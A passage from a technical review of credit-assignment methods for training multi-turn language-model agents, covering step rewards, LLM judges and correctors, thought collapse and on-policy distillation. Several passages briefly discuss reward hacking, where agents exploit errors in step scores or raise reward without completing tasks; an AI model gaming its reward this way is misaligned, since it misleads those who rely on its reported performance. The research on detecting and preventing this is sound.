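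The new method gave slightly better results than Monte Carlo labelling with 16 continuations per step, and it used fewer tokens. Monte Carlo labelling took 1.9 times as many tokens in WebShop and 2.8 times as many in BabyAI. These ratios are modest because attempts are short, at most 6 turns in WebShop and 20 in BabyAI. For a 50-turn trajectory, 16 continuations per step would take about 25 times as many turns as 16 complete attempts. The small difference in quality may be due to the coarse rule used for the Monte Carlo labels, which counted any success as 1.

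### Reading step rewards from probabilities

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, avoid estimating values altogether. Their method, iStar, trains a second language model on pairs of complete trajectories, one better than the other. The reward for a step is

rₜ = β · log [π_scorer(aₜ | hₜ) / π_old(aₜ | hₜ)]

where π_old is the agent before its latest update. If the scorer gives a response twice the probability that the old agent gave it, the reward is β log 2, or about 0.69β. If it gives half the probability, the reward is −0.69β.

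Nobody has to label individual steps, because the probability of a trajectory's responses is the product of the probabilities at each turn. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the step rewards add up to a score for the whole trajectory. DPO trains the scorer to give the better trajectory the higher total by minimising −log σ(total of better − total of worse), where σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The rankings constrain only the totals, but steps still get different rewards because the scorer's probabilities at each turn must sum to 1. It can make one response more likely only by making others less likely.

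The agent's update then combines two advantages:

A(step) = A(whole attempt) + α · A(step reward)

iStar computes both by comparison within the group of attempts at a task. When every attempt fails, the first term is zero but the second usually isn't, so the agent still gets a signal. That signal comes from what the scorer learned on tasks where some attempts did better than others. If the agent never succeeds anywhere, the scorer has nothing to learn from.

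On WebShop, a 7-billion-parameter agent succeeded 86.5% of the time with iStar, compared with 80.1% with GRPO and 77.4% with the method iStar builds on, which uses only outcome rewards. iStar's lead over GiGPO, which compares actions taken in the same situation across attempts, was only 2.4 points, less than the variation between random seeds. In a visual version of Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle in which some mistakes are irreversible, iStar raised the success rate from 86.3% to 91.7%.

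Single-seed tests suggest that performance depends on how the step rewards are defined and combined with the outcome reward. On WebShop, the full method gave 89.1%. Scoring every token instead of every step gave 82.0%, and adding the step rewards to the outcome reward before computing advantages gave 81.3%. In Sokoban, the game's own step penalties (87.5%) helped less than the learned rewards (93.0%).

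iStar also works where no program can check the result, as long as something can rank the attempts. Liu and colleagues tested this in SOTOPIA, where agents hold conversations with private goals and GPT-4o rates from 0 to 10 how well they achieved them. On hard scenarios, iStar raised an 8-billion-parameter agent's score from 7.92 to 8.06 when it talked to itself and from 6.68 to 7.16 when it talked to GPT-4o. The paper describes these gains as 14% and 48%, but they are 0.14 and 0.48 points, or about 2% and 7%.

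### Are separate step labels necessary?

All these methods get step scores from the same final results that ordinary reinforcement learning uses, so they add no new information about the task. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, asked whether that information is enough in principle. They consider a fixed set of n trajectories with H steps each, in which only the total reward of each trajectory is known. Their method looks for a step reward function r̂ whose sums match these totals:

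minimise Σ over trajectories of (r̂(s₁, a₁) + … + r̂(s_H, a_H) − R)²

It then fills in the missing step rewards with r̂ and passes the data to any algorithm that requires them.

When different paths often pass through the same situation, errors in r̂'s step scores can't cancel out on every path at once. Suppose r̂ is 0.3 too high for one way of finding the mug and 0.3 too low for heating it afterwards. These errors cancel in attempts that take both steps, but attempts that found the mug in another way continue from the same situation, so their totals would be 0.3 too low.

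The theorem makes this precise. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in the estimated performance of a policy π is at most a constant times

H^(3/2) · √(C · log(|𝓡|/δ) / n)

Here |𝓡| is the number of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one. For each situation and action, one divides the probability that π reaches that situation and takes that action by the same probability for the policy that collected the data. C, the largest of these ratios, measures *coverage*. It is large if π often does something rare in the data, and infinite if the data never contain it.

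Data with true step rewards also need good coverage in this sense. Earlier analyses of outcome rewards used a much stricter condition, based on the probabilities of whole trajectories, which can be exponentially worse. Jia and colleagues show that outcome rewards don't need the stricter condition, so learning from them takes more data than learning from step rewards by at most a polynomial factor in H. They suggest that any practical advantage of step labels probably comes from weaknesses in the algorithms that learn from outcomes.

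For a given accuracy, the bound on n grows with H³, so a task twice as long may need eight times as many trajectories. This polynomial factor reaches 125,000 at 50 steps. Because this is an upper bound with an unspecified constant, it doesn't determine how much data a real project needs or guarantee that outcome rewards are efficient.

Coverage is a more serious problem for language-model agents. The argument about the mug requires different paths to lead to the same situation, which never happens if the situation is the agent's entire history. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this for language models that choose one token at a time, where the last situation contains the whole trajectory and the two coverage conditions become the same. Suppose a good policy takes each right action with probability 0.9 and the data-collecting policy takes it with probability 0.45. Over 50 turns, C is then at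 least 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. True step rewards have the same problem under this definition, so the theorem still holds, but both guarantees it compares require impossible amounts of data. A real scorer may do better if it learns to ignore irrelevant differences, such as the order in which the agent searched two countertops.

### Advantages as rewards

Jia and colleagues' second result concerns developers who can run new attempts from chosen steps. It says that the advantage function of any policy μ can serve as the process reward, even if μ is weak. Along the trajectories of the agent's policy π, the advantages under μ add up on average to

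J(π) − J(μ)

where J is a policy's expected final reward. Since J(μ) doesn't depend on the agent, a policy that maximises this sum also maximises its own success. If the advantages are only estimates, the loss grows with their error, the number of steps and the coverage of the data.

Rewarding each step with Q can favor a worse policy. Jia and colleagues construct a task in which the policy that collects the most Q in total falls short of the best possible reward by at least a third. Suppose an agent is holding a hot mug at the coffee machine and is almost certain to succeed, so Q gives it nearly 1 point per turn. It then gains more by waiting for ten turns than by finishing, whereas an advantage reward would give it about zero for waiting. Choudhury's use of Q avoids this problem because it only compares actions in the same situation, where Q and the advantage differ by the constant V(s)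 and so rank the actions identically.

Every choice of μ leads to the same best policy, but the result doesn't cover how quickly an agent finds that policy. Setlur and colleagues found that some choices make learning much faster. The theorems also assume that a developer can find the best-fitting reward function and then a nearly optimal policy for it, but with large language models both searches are approximate and take a lot of computation.

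The first theorem also concerns data that has already been collected. An agent that learns online has to find good actions itself, and scoring the actions it already takes more accurately may not help it do so. In Choudhury's experiments, results depended heavily on which situations the agent practised in. In one experiment, the first round of training peaked at 73.9%. With the same scorer, it reached 82% when half of the training situations came from an expert's attempts, and 84% when the agent was prompted to try different strategies. A related method by Choudhury, which learns its scorer from expert demonstrations and uses no outcome rewards, reached 82.8% in one round.

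### Progress as work remaining

Two methods from autumn 2026 compute step scores from final outcomes, without separate step labels. *DeltaTTG* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) measures progress by "token-to-go", the number of tokens an agent still has to write before it completes the task. This number can be counted directly for every turn in any record of a successful attempt.

Within a single record, the number of tokens remaining doesn't indicate whether a response was useful, because it always falls by exactly the response's length. Ye and colleagues therefore train a language model, the progress meter, on attempts by many models. For each history, the meter predicts whether the attempt will succeed and, if so, how many tokens remain. For example, a pointless look at a countertop should leave the estimate of remaining tokens about the same, while finding the mug should lower it.

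The meter then stays fixed while the agent trains, and DeltaTTG uses its estimates to redistribute each attempt's GRPO advantage over the turns:

share of turn t = ρ/T + (1 − ρ) · mₜ / Σm, with ρ = 0.2

In an attempt with a positive advantage, mₜ is the fall in the estimated remaining work during turn t, or zero if the estimate rose. In an attempt with a negative advantage, mₜ is the rise. The average advantage per token stays the same, and no token gets more than five times that average. When the meter predicts failure, a large constant replaces the token count. The negative advantage of a failed attempt therefore goes mainly to the turn where the prediction changes from success to failure, such as taking the cup. If the prediction never changes, it goes to the last turn. If every attempt in a group fails, the agent still learns nothing from that group, because there is no advantage to redistribute.

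A 4-billion-parameter agent averaged 67.1 with GRPO and 72.9 with DeltaTTG across three sets of tasks (ALFWorld, searching scientific papers and calling software functions). An 8-billion-parameter agent averaged 59.3 with GRPO and 66.5 with DeltaTTG. The smaller agent solved 91.7% of ALFWorld tasks in familiar rooms with either DeltaTTG or DAPO, but DeltaTTG took about as much computing time as GRPO, while DAPO took 2.7 times as much. Each result comes from a single training run, so the differences may be partly due to chance.

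The meter is surprisingly inaccurate. On AgentProcessBench, a version of it distinguished helpful from harmful steps in 56.9% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. The meters that Ye and colleagues used in training each specialised in one type of task and may have been more accurate. A weak signal may also be enough here, because a wrong estimate can change how strongly the agent learns from a step but not whether it learns to do more or less of it. The signal does seem to matter, since with an untrained meter, success in familiar rooms was 81.4%, the same as with GRPO.

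### Learning to judge steps by judging outcomes

TIPS, a method from Fan, Cong and colleagues, trains a scorer rather than an agent. The scorer is a language model that reads a finished attempt, reasons about it in writing, labels each step as right or wrong, and predicts whether the attempt succeeded. Training rewards only this prediction. The model's reasoning and step labels improve as a side effect if checking the steps helps it predict the outcome.

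Whether it helps depends on the task. Fan and colleagues derive a lower bound on the information about step correctness that the written reasoning must contain:

information about steps ≥ difficulty − error − looseness

The difficulty measures how uncertain the outcome is before the model has reasoned about it. The error term grows as the model's predictions get less accurate. The looseness measures how uncertain the outcome would remain even if one knew which steps were correct. The looseness is close to zero in mathematics, since a solution with no wrong step has the right answer. But an agent can take only reasonable steps and still fail because it stopped searching too early, or succeed despite several mistakes.

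The results fit this analysis. After training on 3,200 solutions with known outcomes, a 4-billion-parameter model improved from 60.3 to 85.2 on ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in mathematical solutions. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored about 79 without special training. On AgentProcessBench, the same model's accuracy at finding the first wrong step rose only from 43.7% to 49.1%. The best model in the benchmark's original tests reached 65.8%.

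Training can also improve a model's predictions of the outcome while making its step labels worse. One 7-billion-parameter model's step labels improved at first and then deteriorated, while its predictions stayed good. Training improved another model's step labels by 13.9 points with the written reasoning, but by only 0.7 points without it.

A scorer that computes rewards from probability ratios, much as iStar does, reached only 41.5 on ProcessBench even with 197,000 examples. This result is compatible with iStar's success in training agents, because a scorer may help improve a policy without being good at finding errors, which is what ProcessBench measures.

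### When step scores and outcomes conflict

If a scorer's estimates are wrong, an agent that maximises them may learn to do something other than complete the task. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to step rewards in general in *RSPO*, but the problem can also arise with their own scorer. It gives each step a reward between −1 and 1 and is trained to make the rewards in an attempt add up to the final result, which is the same regression that Jia and colleagues analysed. Its errors would be small if its training data covered the situations the agent meets, but an agent that trains on these rewards soon reaches situations outside that data.

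RSPO (reward-swap policy optimization) uses step rewards to find new behaviour and outcome rewards to decide whether to keep it. Each cycle has four stages:

1. A copy of the agent trains on the step rewards for a while.
2. The copy attempts tasks, and its attempts go into a store.
3. Final outcomes replace the step rewards on all the stored attempts.
4. The original agent trains on outcome rewards, with seven-eighths of each batch from its own attempts and one-eighth from the most successful stored ones.

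If the copy has learned to collect step rewards without completing tasks, its attempts get an outcome reward of 0, so training does not push the original agent to imitate them. If the copy has found a new way to succeed, the original agent can learn a solution it might never have found alone. The paper reports that, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the method's success rates were 5.7% higher than GRPO's on ALFWorld and 5.5% higher on WebShop. They were 8.6% and 12% higher than PPO's. The method used the same batch size as GRPO, but training and running the copy takes additional computation.

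*Process Reward Informed Tree Rollout for Effective Multi-Turn RL* (Li, Li et al., 2026) also keeps step scores out of the reward and uses them to decide which attempts to branch and which to stop. Its method, PATR, starts four attempts at a software task and pauses them every 13 steps for scoring. It splits each of the two most promising attempts into two continuations and stops any attempt that scores far below the others or keeps repeating itself. All the attempts then form one group for GRPO, which uses only their final outcomes.

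Such a tree assigns some credit by itself. When two continuations of the same attempt end differently, training on the better one raises the probability of their shared beginning and training on the worse one lowers it. These effects partly cancel, so the steps after the split, where the difference arose, get most of the signal. This resembles Monte Carlo labelling, except that the agent also trains on every continuation.

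A 4-billion-parameter agent solved 22.2% of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified after GRPO training and 27.2% after PATR. It solved 24.8% after training with a tree that split attempts at random, so about half of the gain came from the tree and half from the scores. The gain from the scores amounts to 12 problems. The result is also sensitive to the settings, since the agent solved 22.0% when PATR split only the best attempt, into three continuations. On a simple navigation game, scores mattered much more for a small model, which succeeded 75.8% of the time with them and 56.3% with random splits.

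PATR doesn't fully separate scores from rewards. An attempt that the scorer stops early stays in the group as a failure, and keeping these attempts improved the results from 25.8% to 27.2%. But if a stopped attempt would have succeeded, GRPO wrongly makes its steps less likely, and the error isn't corrected because the attempt never reaches a final outcome.

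## Large models as judges and correctors of single steps

A large general-purpose model can assess a step by reading it, without restarts or a record of earlier successes. Developers use such a model either as a *judge*, which reads the situation and the agent's response and returns a score, or as a *corrector*, which returns a better version of the agent's reasoning.

The difference between judging and correcting matters most when the agent is weak, because a score can only favour something the agent already does occasionally. If the agent misreads the same card in all eight attempts at a card game, a perfect judge gives every reading the same low score, and comparing them teaches the agent nothing. A corrector would write down the right card. But a wrong correction can do more damage than a wrong score, because the agent learns to reproduce it word for word.

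### Judges with written criteria

Several methods from 2026 give the judge a *rubric*, a list of criteria in ordinary language. In *ARCO*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained agents that answer questions by searching. ARCO's scorer writes three criteria for each action, such as whether a search targets the right entity. It rates the action from −1 to 1 on each criterion and averages the ratings.

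The scorer is a small model trained alongside the agent, and its step scores must add up to the final result, as in the regression that Jia and colleagues analysed. GPT-5.4, a large model, supplies only the first examples of rubrics and scores. It annotates attempts by a weaker model because a near-perfect model would make too few mistakes for the scorer to learn from.

A 4-billion-parameter agent trained with ARCO gave exactly the right answer to 42.8% of 500 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two articles. The better of two methods with outcome rewards alone reached 41.0%, nine fewer correct answers. The written criteria seem to help, since accuracy fell to 39.8% without them and to 38.0% with the same three criteria for every step. Tian and colleagues also tested three methods in which a fixed external model judged whole attempts against a rubric, and these reached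 32.2% to 38.0%, less than outcome rewards alone.

*ARBOR* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had more success with an external judge, although its judge compares whole attempts rather than single steps. It picks which of two attempts at the same question searched better by a written criterion, such as whether the agent stopped once it had enough evidence. ARBOR reuses its criteria across questions and drops any whose scores no longer correlate with correct answers. It adds the scores to the outcome reward with a weight of 0.1.

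For an 8-billion-parameter agent, this reduced the share of groups with identical rewards from 40.7% to 23.4%. Accuracy was 2.0 to 4.2 points higher than with GRPO across three model sizes. The model that judged the attempts in training also graded these final answers, but the trend was the same with a different grader. The gains were 1.5 to 2.0 points when only exact matches with the reference answer counted as correct.

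ARBOR's small weight and its check against correct answers are sensible precautions. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) concludes that step scores often help to choose among finished solutions but have a less clear advantage in reinforcement learning, where the agent can learn to exploit errors in the scores. This is known as reward hacking.

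### Thought collapse

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a corrector in *GTR* after finding that outcome rewards could ruin an agent's reasoning. They trained LLaVA-7B, an open model that reads images, on Points24, a card game in which the agent builds a formula equal to 24. The reward was 10 for a correct formula and −1 for each illegal action or wrong final formula. Plain PPO led to *thought collapse*, in which the agent's thoughts soon became repetitive and unrelated to the cards.

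In one of their records, the agent begins with "(10−" and then tries to append 7, 8 or 2 at every turn, although none of these is allowed. The cards never change, but the agent lists a different hand in its thoughts almost every time and repeats false equations such as (10 − 8) × (5 + 6) = 24. In ALFWorld, an agent that should put a keychain in a safe keeps concluding that the image contains nothing useful and issuing the command "look".

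A model with 13 billion parameters collapsed in the same way, and doubling the training from 15,000 to 30,000 steps didn't help. Collapse was rare in simpler card games, which take about five steps.

Wei and colleagues attribute the collapse to rewards that depend only on the action. PPO needs a probability for each response, and their implementation computes it as

log π(response) = λ · log π(thought) + log π(action), with λ = 0.5 on Points24

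A reward for a lucky action therefore also strengthens any bad reasoning that led to it, and a penalty can weaken the model's reasoning even when it read the cards correctly. The model won only 3% of games before reinforcement learning, so nearly all its feedback was penalties.

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, offer a different explanation for a closely related failure, which they call template collapse. To test for it, they take a thought and calculate which of, say, 64 situations the model would have been most likely to write it in. The calculation usually picks the right situation if the thought fits it, but only about one time in 64 if the agent uses templates. An agent can fail this test even when its thoughts vary a lot within each situation, so the usual measures of diversity don't detect the problem.

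Wang and colleagues argue that an agent's thoughts grow alike because of tasks where all attempts earn similar rewards. The learning signal from these tasks is weak, but training usually includes other terms that keep the policy close to its starting point and its outputs varied. These terms remain at full strength and push in the same direction in every situation, which gradually erases the differences between the agent's thoughts. The researchers therefore drop the tasks with the least varied rewards before each update. Without a teacher, this raised a 3-billion-parameter agent's best success rate in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban from 12.9% to 28.9%. An image-reading agent of the same size, also trained without a teacher, improved from 19.5% to 79.0% at crossing a slippery grid.

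In a direct test, Wang and colleagues ranked tasks by how much their rewards varied and trained a separate agent on each quarter. Performance fell steadily from the quarter with the most reward variation to the quarter with the least. The two explanations are compatible, because an agent that almost never wins gets little useful variation in reward, and a corrector gives it a signal that depends on the cards at every turn. But their environments don't include Points24, so it remains open whether filtering alone would have prevented the collapse there.

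### Correcting thoughts and rewarding actions

Wei and colleagues' method is guided thought reinforcement (GTR). It adds a corrector, GPT-4o, to ordinary PPO training. Suppose the cards are 2, 4, 8 and 10 and the formula so far is "10+". One turn of training then works as follows:

1. The agent looks at the cards and the formula and writes a thought and an action. It misreads the 8 as a 9 and chooses "9".
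2. GPT-4o receives the same image and the agent's thought. It answers set questions about which cards are on the table, whether the agent read them correctly, whether the formula it is aiming for works, and whether its action leads there. It can run a program that lists every formula equal to 24.
3. Having found an error, GPT-4o rewrites the thought to say that the cards are 2, 4, 8 and 10, that 10 + 8 + 4 + 2 = 24, and that the next character should be 8.
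4. The environment carries out the agent's own action, "9", which is illegal and costs 1.
5. The action and its reward go into a store that holds only the current round's data. The corrected thought goes into a second store, which keeps every correction since training began.

After collecting enough turns, the program updates the agent to minimise the sum of two losses:

loss = average of L_PPO over recent actions + average of L_thought over all stored corrections

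L_PPO is the PPO objective with its sign reversed and ε = 0.1, and L_thought is the usual supervised fine-tuning loss on the corrected thoughts. In the example, L_PPO makes "9" less likely, and L_thought makes the agent more likely to write that the cards are 2, 4, 8 and 10. The corrected thought strongly suggests the next action, but the agent never trains to copy an action from GPT-4o, so PPO can still make the suggested action less likely if it leads to low reward.

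Keeping old corrections, an idea from the imitation-learning method DAgger, stops the student from forgetting what it learned in earlier rounds. GTR also gives a small reward for correctly formatted responses and ends a game as soon as the student can no longer reach 24.

### Results on cards and household tasks

After 15,000 steps of training on Points24, Wei and colleagues obtained these results:

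| Player | Games won | Average total reward |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B before reinforcement learning | 3.0% | −15.30 |
| PPO alone | 2.5% | −12.95 |
| imitation of corrected thoughts alone | 11.0% | −2.88 |
| GTR | 17.5% | −2.17 |
| GPT-4o | 2.5% | −6.35 |
| GPT-4o with tools (the corrector) | 13.5% | −3.59 |

More than half of the improvement came from imitation. PPO alone achieved nothing, but it added 6.5 points when the agent also imitated corrected thoughts. This would be expected if rewards help only once the agent can read the cards and sometimes wins.

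All the success rates are multiples of 0.5%, which is consistent with a test of 200 games. If so, GTR's lead over PPO alone is far too large to be chance. Its four-point lead over the corrector would be only eight games, or about one standard error, and its lead over imitation alone would be just under two. The success rates are low partly because some hands can't make 24.

For ALFWorld, Wei and colleagues removed the text descriptions of the rooms, leaving the agent with images and a list of its past actions. The model started at 6% and reached 17% with GTR and 4% with PPO alone. The GTR and PPO figures are the highest points on their training curves, so a finished run may score lower. GTR also did better than PPO in an easier card game, where the agent has to make 12 from two cards, succeeding 94.5% of the time compared with 48.0%.

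Wei and colleagues later repeated the two main experiments with a stronger student, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and longer training. On Points24, this model won 22.0% of games before reinforcement learning. Plain PPO reduced its win rate to 3.5%, while GTR raised it to 44.5%. Every method ended hopeless games early, so early stopping can't explain GTR's advantage. The drop under PPO is also stronger evidence of collapse than the original experiment, in which LLaVA had little ability to lose. On ALFWorld, however, the new student reached only 16% with GTR, compared with 8% for PPO alone and 42% for GPT-4o.

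The evidence for GTR comes from one family of card games and one household simulator, with 7-billion-parameter students. The corrector is now an old model. A current one would probably make fewer mistakes, but a current student might also need less correction.

### Which parts of the method matter

Wei and colleagues also tested variations of GTR on Points24. In one, the agent's only guidance was a judge's scores for its thoughts. The agent earned somewhat more total reward but didn't win more games. An agent can raise its total reward by avoiding illegal actions without completing a correct formula. Wei and colleagues also suspect reward hacking and argue that a single number carries too little information.

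This comparison doesn't show that judges work poorly in general, because an agent that wins 3% of its games takes few good steps for a judge to reward. Tian and colleagues' agent could answer 35.4% of the HotpotQA questions before reinforcement learning, so its scorer had much more good behaviour to pick out.

The whole gain disappeared when GPT-4o had no tools. Without the program that lists solutions, it won only 2.5% of games as a player, and its corrections were often illogical. In the later experiments, the original LLaVA student won 6.5% of games with a 72-billion-parameter open model as corrector. It won none with a 7-billion-parameter one, which couldn't produce valid corrections. A corrector evidently has to be good at the particular task, not just generally capable.

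Training the student to imitate the corrector's actions as well as its thoughts also gave worse results. GPT-4o sometimes approved responses in which the action didn't match the thought. If the student imitates such a response in full, it learns the wrong action from the corrector, which works against the reward from the game. If it imitates only the thoughts, it learns which actions to take from the game's reward.

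Another variation gradually reduced the weight of the thought loss, so that the agent would imitate at first and explore freely later. Its success rate never climbed as GTR's did, and its reasoning again showed signs of collapse. The corrections thus seem to have stabilized the agent's reasoning while they were applied, but without a lasting effect. Wei and colleagues report only one schedule, though, and a later or slower reduction might have worked.

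Without the store of old corrections, the agent improved at first and then stalled. Even with the full method, progress slowed in the longer experiments. Wei and colleagues attribute this slowdown to the corrector, which stays the same while the student improves. They later replaced it with a teacher made from the student's earlier versions.

### How a student can pass its teacher

The student trained with GTR won more games of Points24 than the model that corrected it. The lead was small in the first experiment, but in the second the student won 44.5% of its games while the corrector's own win rate was still 13.5%.

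A student can overtake its teacher by removing a few of the teacher's errors, partly because errors at single steps compound. In a ten-step game where one mistake means a loss, raising accuracy per step from 82% to 84% raises the share of wins from about 13.5% to 17.5%. The reward from the game makes this improvement possible because it makes the student less likely to repeat an action that fails, even if the corrector approved it.

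The comparison also favours the student, which was trained on this one game for thousands of steps, while GPT-4o had only instructions and a tool. GPT-4o may be better at correcting than at playing. As a corrector, it starts from the student's attempt, works through a list of questions and can keep the same target formula from turn to turn. This would explain why the Qwen student still benefited from GPT-4o's corrections, even though the student was the better player from the start.

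*Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides clearer evidence of what reinforcement learning adds. The students solve mathematics problems with a code interpreter and answer factual questions by searching. When a student fails, a 72-billion-parameter teacher finds the earliest wrong step and replaces only that one. The student continues from there, and the teacher may intervene again if the student makes another mistake. If the student eventually succeeds, the whole attempt becomes a demonstration for supervised fine-tuning, with the success serving as a check on the corrections.

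In the next stage, the student practises from the point just before its original error. A correct final answer earns the full reward. If the answer is wrong, the student can still earn 0.5 for making the same correction as the teacher, or 0.1 for a well-formed step that differs from the original error. Starting late shortens the attempts, which makes the learning signal less noisy.

A 7-billion-parameter student had the following average scores on eight benchmarks:

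| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| imitation of the teacher's complete attempts | 43.0 |
| the same, followed by GRPO | 48.2 |
| fine-tuning on corrected attempts | 46.1 |
| the same, followed by reinforcement learning from before the error | 52.3 |
| (72-billion-parameter teacher, without training) | 51.1 |

The student outscored its teacher only after reinforcement learning with the extra rewards at the corrected step. It averaged 49.7 without those rewards and 48.4 when it trained from the beginning of each task.

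Lyu and colleagues also set aside 200 tasks that the student had failed even after several corrections. After fine-tuning on corrected attempts at other tasks, the student solved 17.3% of the mathematics problems and 20.4% of the search questions in this set. Reinforcement learning raised these figures to 24.3% and 26.3%. In one search question, the student had to name the role that the co-star of a certain film was best known for. Before reinforcement learning, it found several of the actor's roles and returned the first plausible one. Afterwards, it ran an extra search to check a role before answering. The teacher's corrections had not led to a solution on this task, so the student can't have copied one from them.

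The student beat the teacher by only 1.2 points overall and did worse on three of the eight benchmarks. It had also trained on the same kinds of questions as some of those in the tests, while the teacher had only a prompt. The result shows that correction and reinforcement learning can make a small model a very good specialist, but not that the student surpassed the teacher in general ability.

### Correcting after the student has gone wrong

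Correctors are most useful on students' own attempts, which give them far more to correct than teachers' attempts do. *Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy* (2026) compares records of students and teachers working on the same kinds of tasks. Between 82.7% and 85.0% of the students' histories contained an earlier uncorrected error, compared with 14.0% to 19.1% of the teachers'. However, the teacher's steps were less useful when it continued the student's half-written reasoning than when it wrote the whole step.

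*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) measures how strongly a student's errors can mislead a teacher. The teacher completed solutions that a student had begun. As the student's part grew longer, the share of correct completions fell from 82% to 29%, and the share that ended in the student's own wrong answer rose from 1% to 35%. The teacher's accuracy varied much less when it only had to point out errors. Between 73% and 81% of the errors it flagged were real, even where its completions nearly always failed. The test didn't measure how many errors the teacher missed.

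A large model can thus judge a step reliably even when it is poor at suggesting the next one. This supports Lyu and colleagues' decision to discard the wrong step before continuing, and GTR's practice of having the corrector read the cards itself before it rewrites the thought.

*SteerDistill* (2026) has the student, not the teacher, write the corrected step. The teacher compares a failed attempt with a successful one at the same task, finds the turn where they diverge and writes guidance for the student. The student returns to the state before the error and rewrites the turn. If the new version fails a check, the teacher revises its guidance and the student tries again. Only versions that pass become training examples, so the student learns from text close to what it would have written anyway. But the method needs an environment that can return to an earlier state, and a successful attempt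 to compare with each failed one.

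## On-policy distillation: a teacher that grades every token

*On-policy distillation* (OPD) trains the student on text it wrote itself, whereas a corrector's text may contain words the student might never have produced. The teacher grades every token. Training raises the probability of tokens to which the teacher assigns a higher probability than the student did, and lowers it for tokens to which the teacher assigns a lower one. A 5,000-token attempt therefore gives 5,000 separate signals, whether or not it succeeds.

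### How the grading works

One round of training has four stages:

1. The student attempts a task and records the probability it gave to each token it wrote.
2. The teacher, whose parameters stay fixed, reads the attempt and computes its own probability for each of those tokens, given exactly the same preceding text.
3. A program subtracts the logarithm of the student's probability from the logarithm of the teacher's.
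4. The result replaces the advantage in an ordinary policy update. Observations from the environment get no signal, because the student didn't write them.

In symbols, the signal for one token is

log π_teacher(token | preceding text) − log π_student(token | preceding text)

Suppose the household agent has found no mug on the first countertop and has three possible actions, each treated as a single token for simplicity.

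| Next action | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Signal if the student chooses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| take the cup | 0.7 | 0.1 | ln(0.1/0.7) ≈ −1.95 |
| go to the other countertop | 0.2 | 0.8 | ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ +1.39 |
| open the microwave | 0.1 | 0.1 | ln(0.1/0.1) = 0 |

If the student takes the cup, the signal of −1.95 makes that choice less likely next time.

The teacher judges each token based on everything before it, including the student's mistakes. *On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 post by Kevin Lu for the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, illustrates this with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. A small student got the question wrong by treating it as pure arithmetic. The teacher heavily penalized the words that began the wrong line of reasoning but not the final answer, which was predictable from that reasoning. Similarly, the household agent would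 get a large penalty for taking the cup but probably a small one for heating it afterwards.

Grading every token assigns blame more sensibly than a final reward does, but it measures agreement with the teacher, not the chance of success. Each token's penalty also excludes the penalties for later tokens that it led to. Lu found that including them didn't improve results.

### Reverse and forward KL

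The average signal in the table has a name. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and it has two directions:

reverse KL = Σ student(a) · ln[student(a) / teacher(a)]

forward KL = Σ teacher(a) · ln[teacher(a) / student(a)]

For the three actions, these come to

reverse KL = 0.7 · ln 7 + 0.2 · ln 0.25 + 0.1 · ln 1 ≈ 1.08

forward KL = 0.1 · ln(1/7) + 0.8 · ln 4 + 0.1 · ln 1 ≈ 0.91

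Reverse KL and forward KL are both zero only when the student matches the teacher exactly. Reverse KL weights each action by the student's probability, so developers can estimate it from the student's own attempts. The average signal equals the negative of the reverse KL, so a student that maximises the signal minimises the reverse KL. Forward KL weights each action by the teacher's probability, so developers need text the teacher wrote to estimate it. Supervised fine-tuning on a teacher's demonstrations minimises forward KL.

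The choice between reverse and forward KL matters most when the student can't match the teacher exactly. Suppose the teacher searches the other countertop or a cupboard with probability 0.49 each, and takes the cup with probability 0.02. One student nearly always searches the countertop (0.98, 0.01 and 0.01). Another picks each action a third of the time. Reverse KL is slightly lower for the first student (0.63 against 0.68), because it nearly always picks an action the teacher is likely to take. Forward KL is much lower for the second (0.32 against 1.58), because that student gives substantial probability to both of the teacher's likely actions, even though it takes the cup a third of the time. Researchers call reverse KL *mode-seeking* and forward KL *mass-covering*.

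Like a judge's scores, reverse KL can do little to reinforce a good action that the student rarely tries. Lu therefore first fine-tunes the student on a teacher's text to introduce new behaviour, then uses OPD to choose among the behaviours the student already has.

Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, tried forward KL, reverse KL and several mixtures of the two. When the student summarized news articles, moving from forward towards reverse KL made its summaries less varied but often better, especially when it sampled freely instead of always picking the most likely word. The best choice depended on the task.

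### From small translators to large models

Agarwal and colleagues took the basic idea from DAgger, in which an expert labels the situations that a learner itself reaches. Earlier distillation of language models mostly used a fixed set of texts, so the teacher gave no feedback on the student's own mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues trained students of 77 million to 800 million parameters with a teacher of about 3 billion. They compared the two models' probabilities over the whole vocabulary at each position, not just for the token the student chose. The students improved about twice as much as with earlier distillation methods (2.1 times as much on summaries, 1.7 on translation and 1.9 on arithmetic problems).

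They also showed how to combine the teacher's judgment with a reward for the task itself:

maximise (1 − α) · reward − α · divergence from the teacher

With α = 1 the student only imitates, and with α = 0 this is ordinary reinforcement learning.

Lu's post applied the method to larger models that solve competition mathematics, and argued mainly that it needs less compute than reinforcement learning. It cites a report on Qwen3, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. In that report, a model that had learned from a teacher's examples solved 55.0% of the problems in the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). Reinforcement learning raised this score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while OPD raised it to 74.4% in 1,800.

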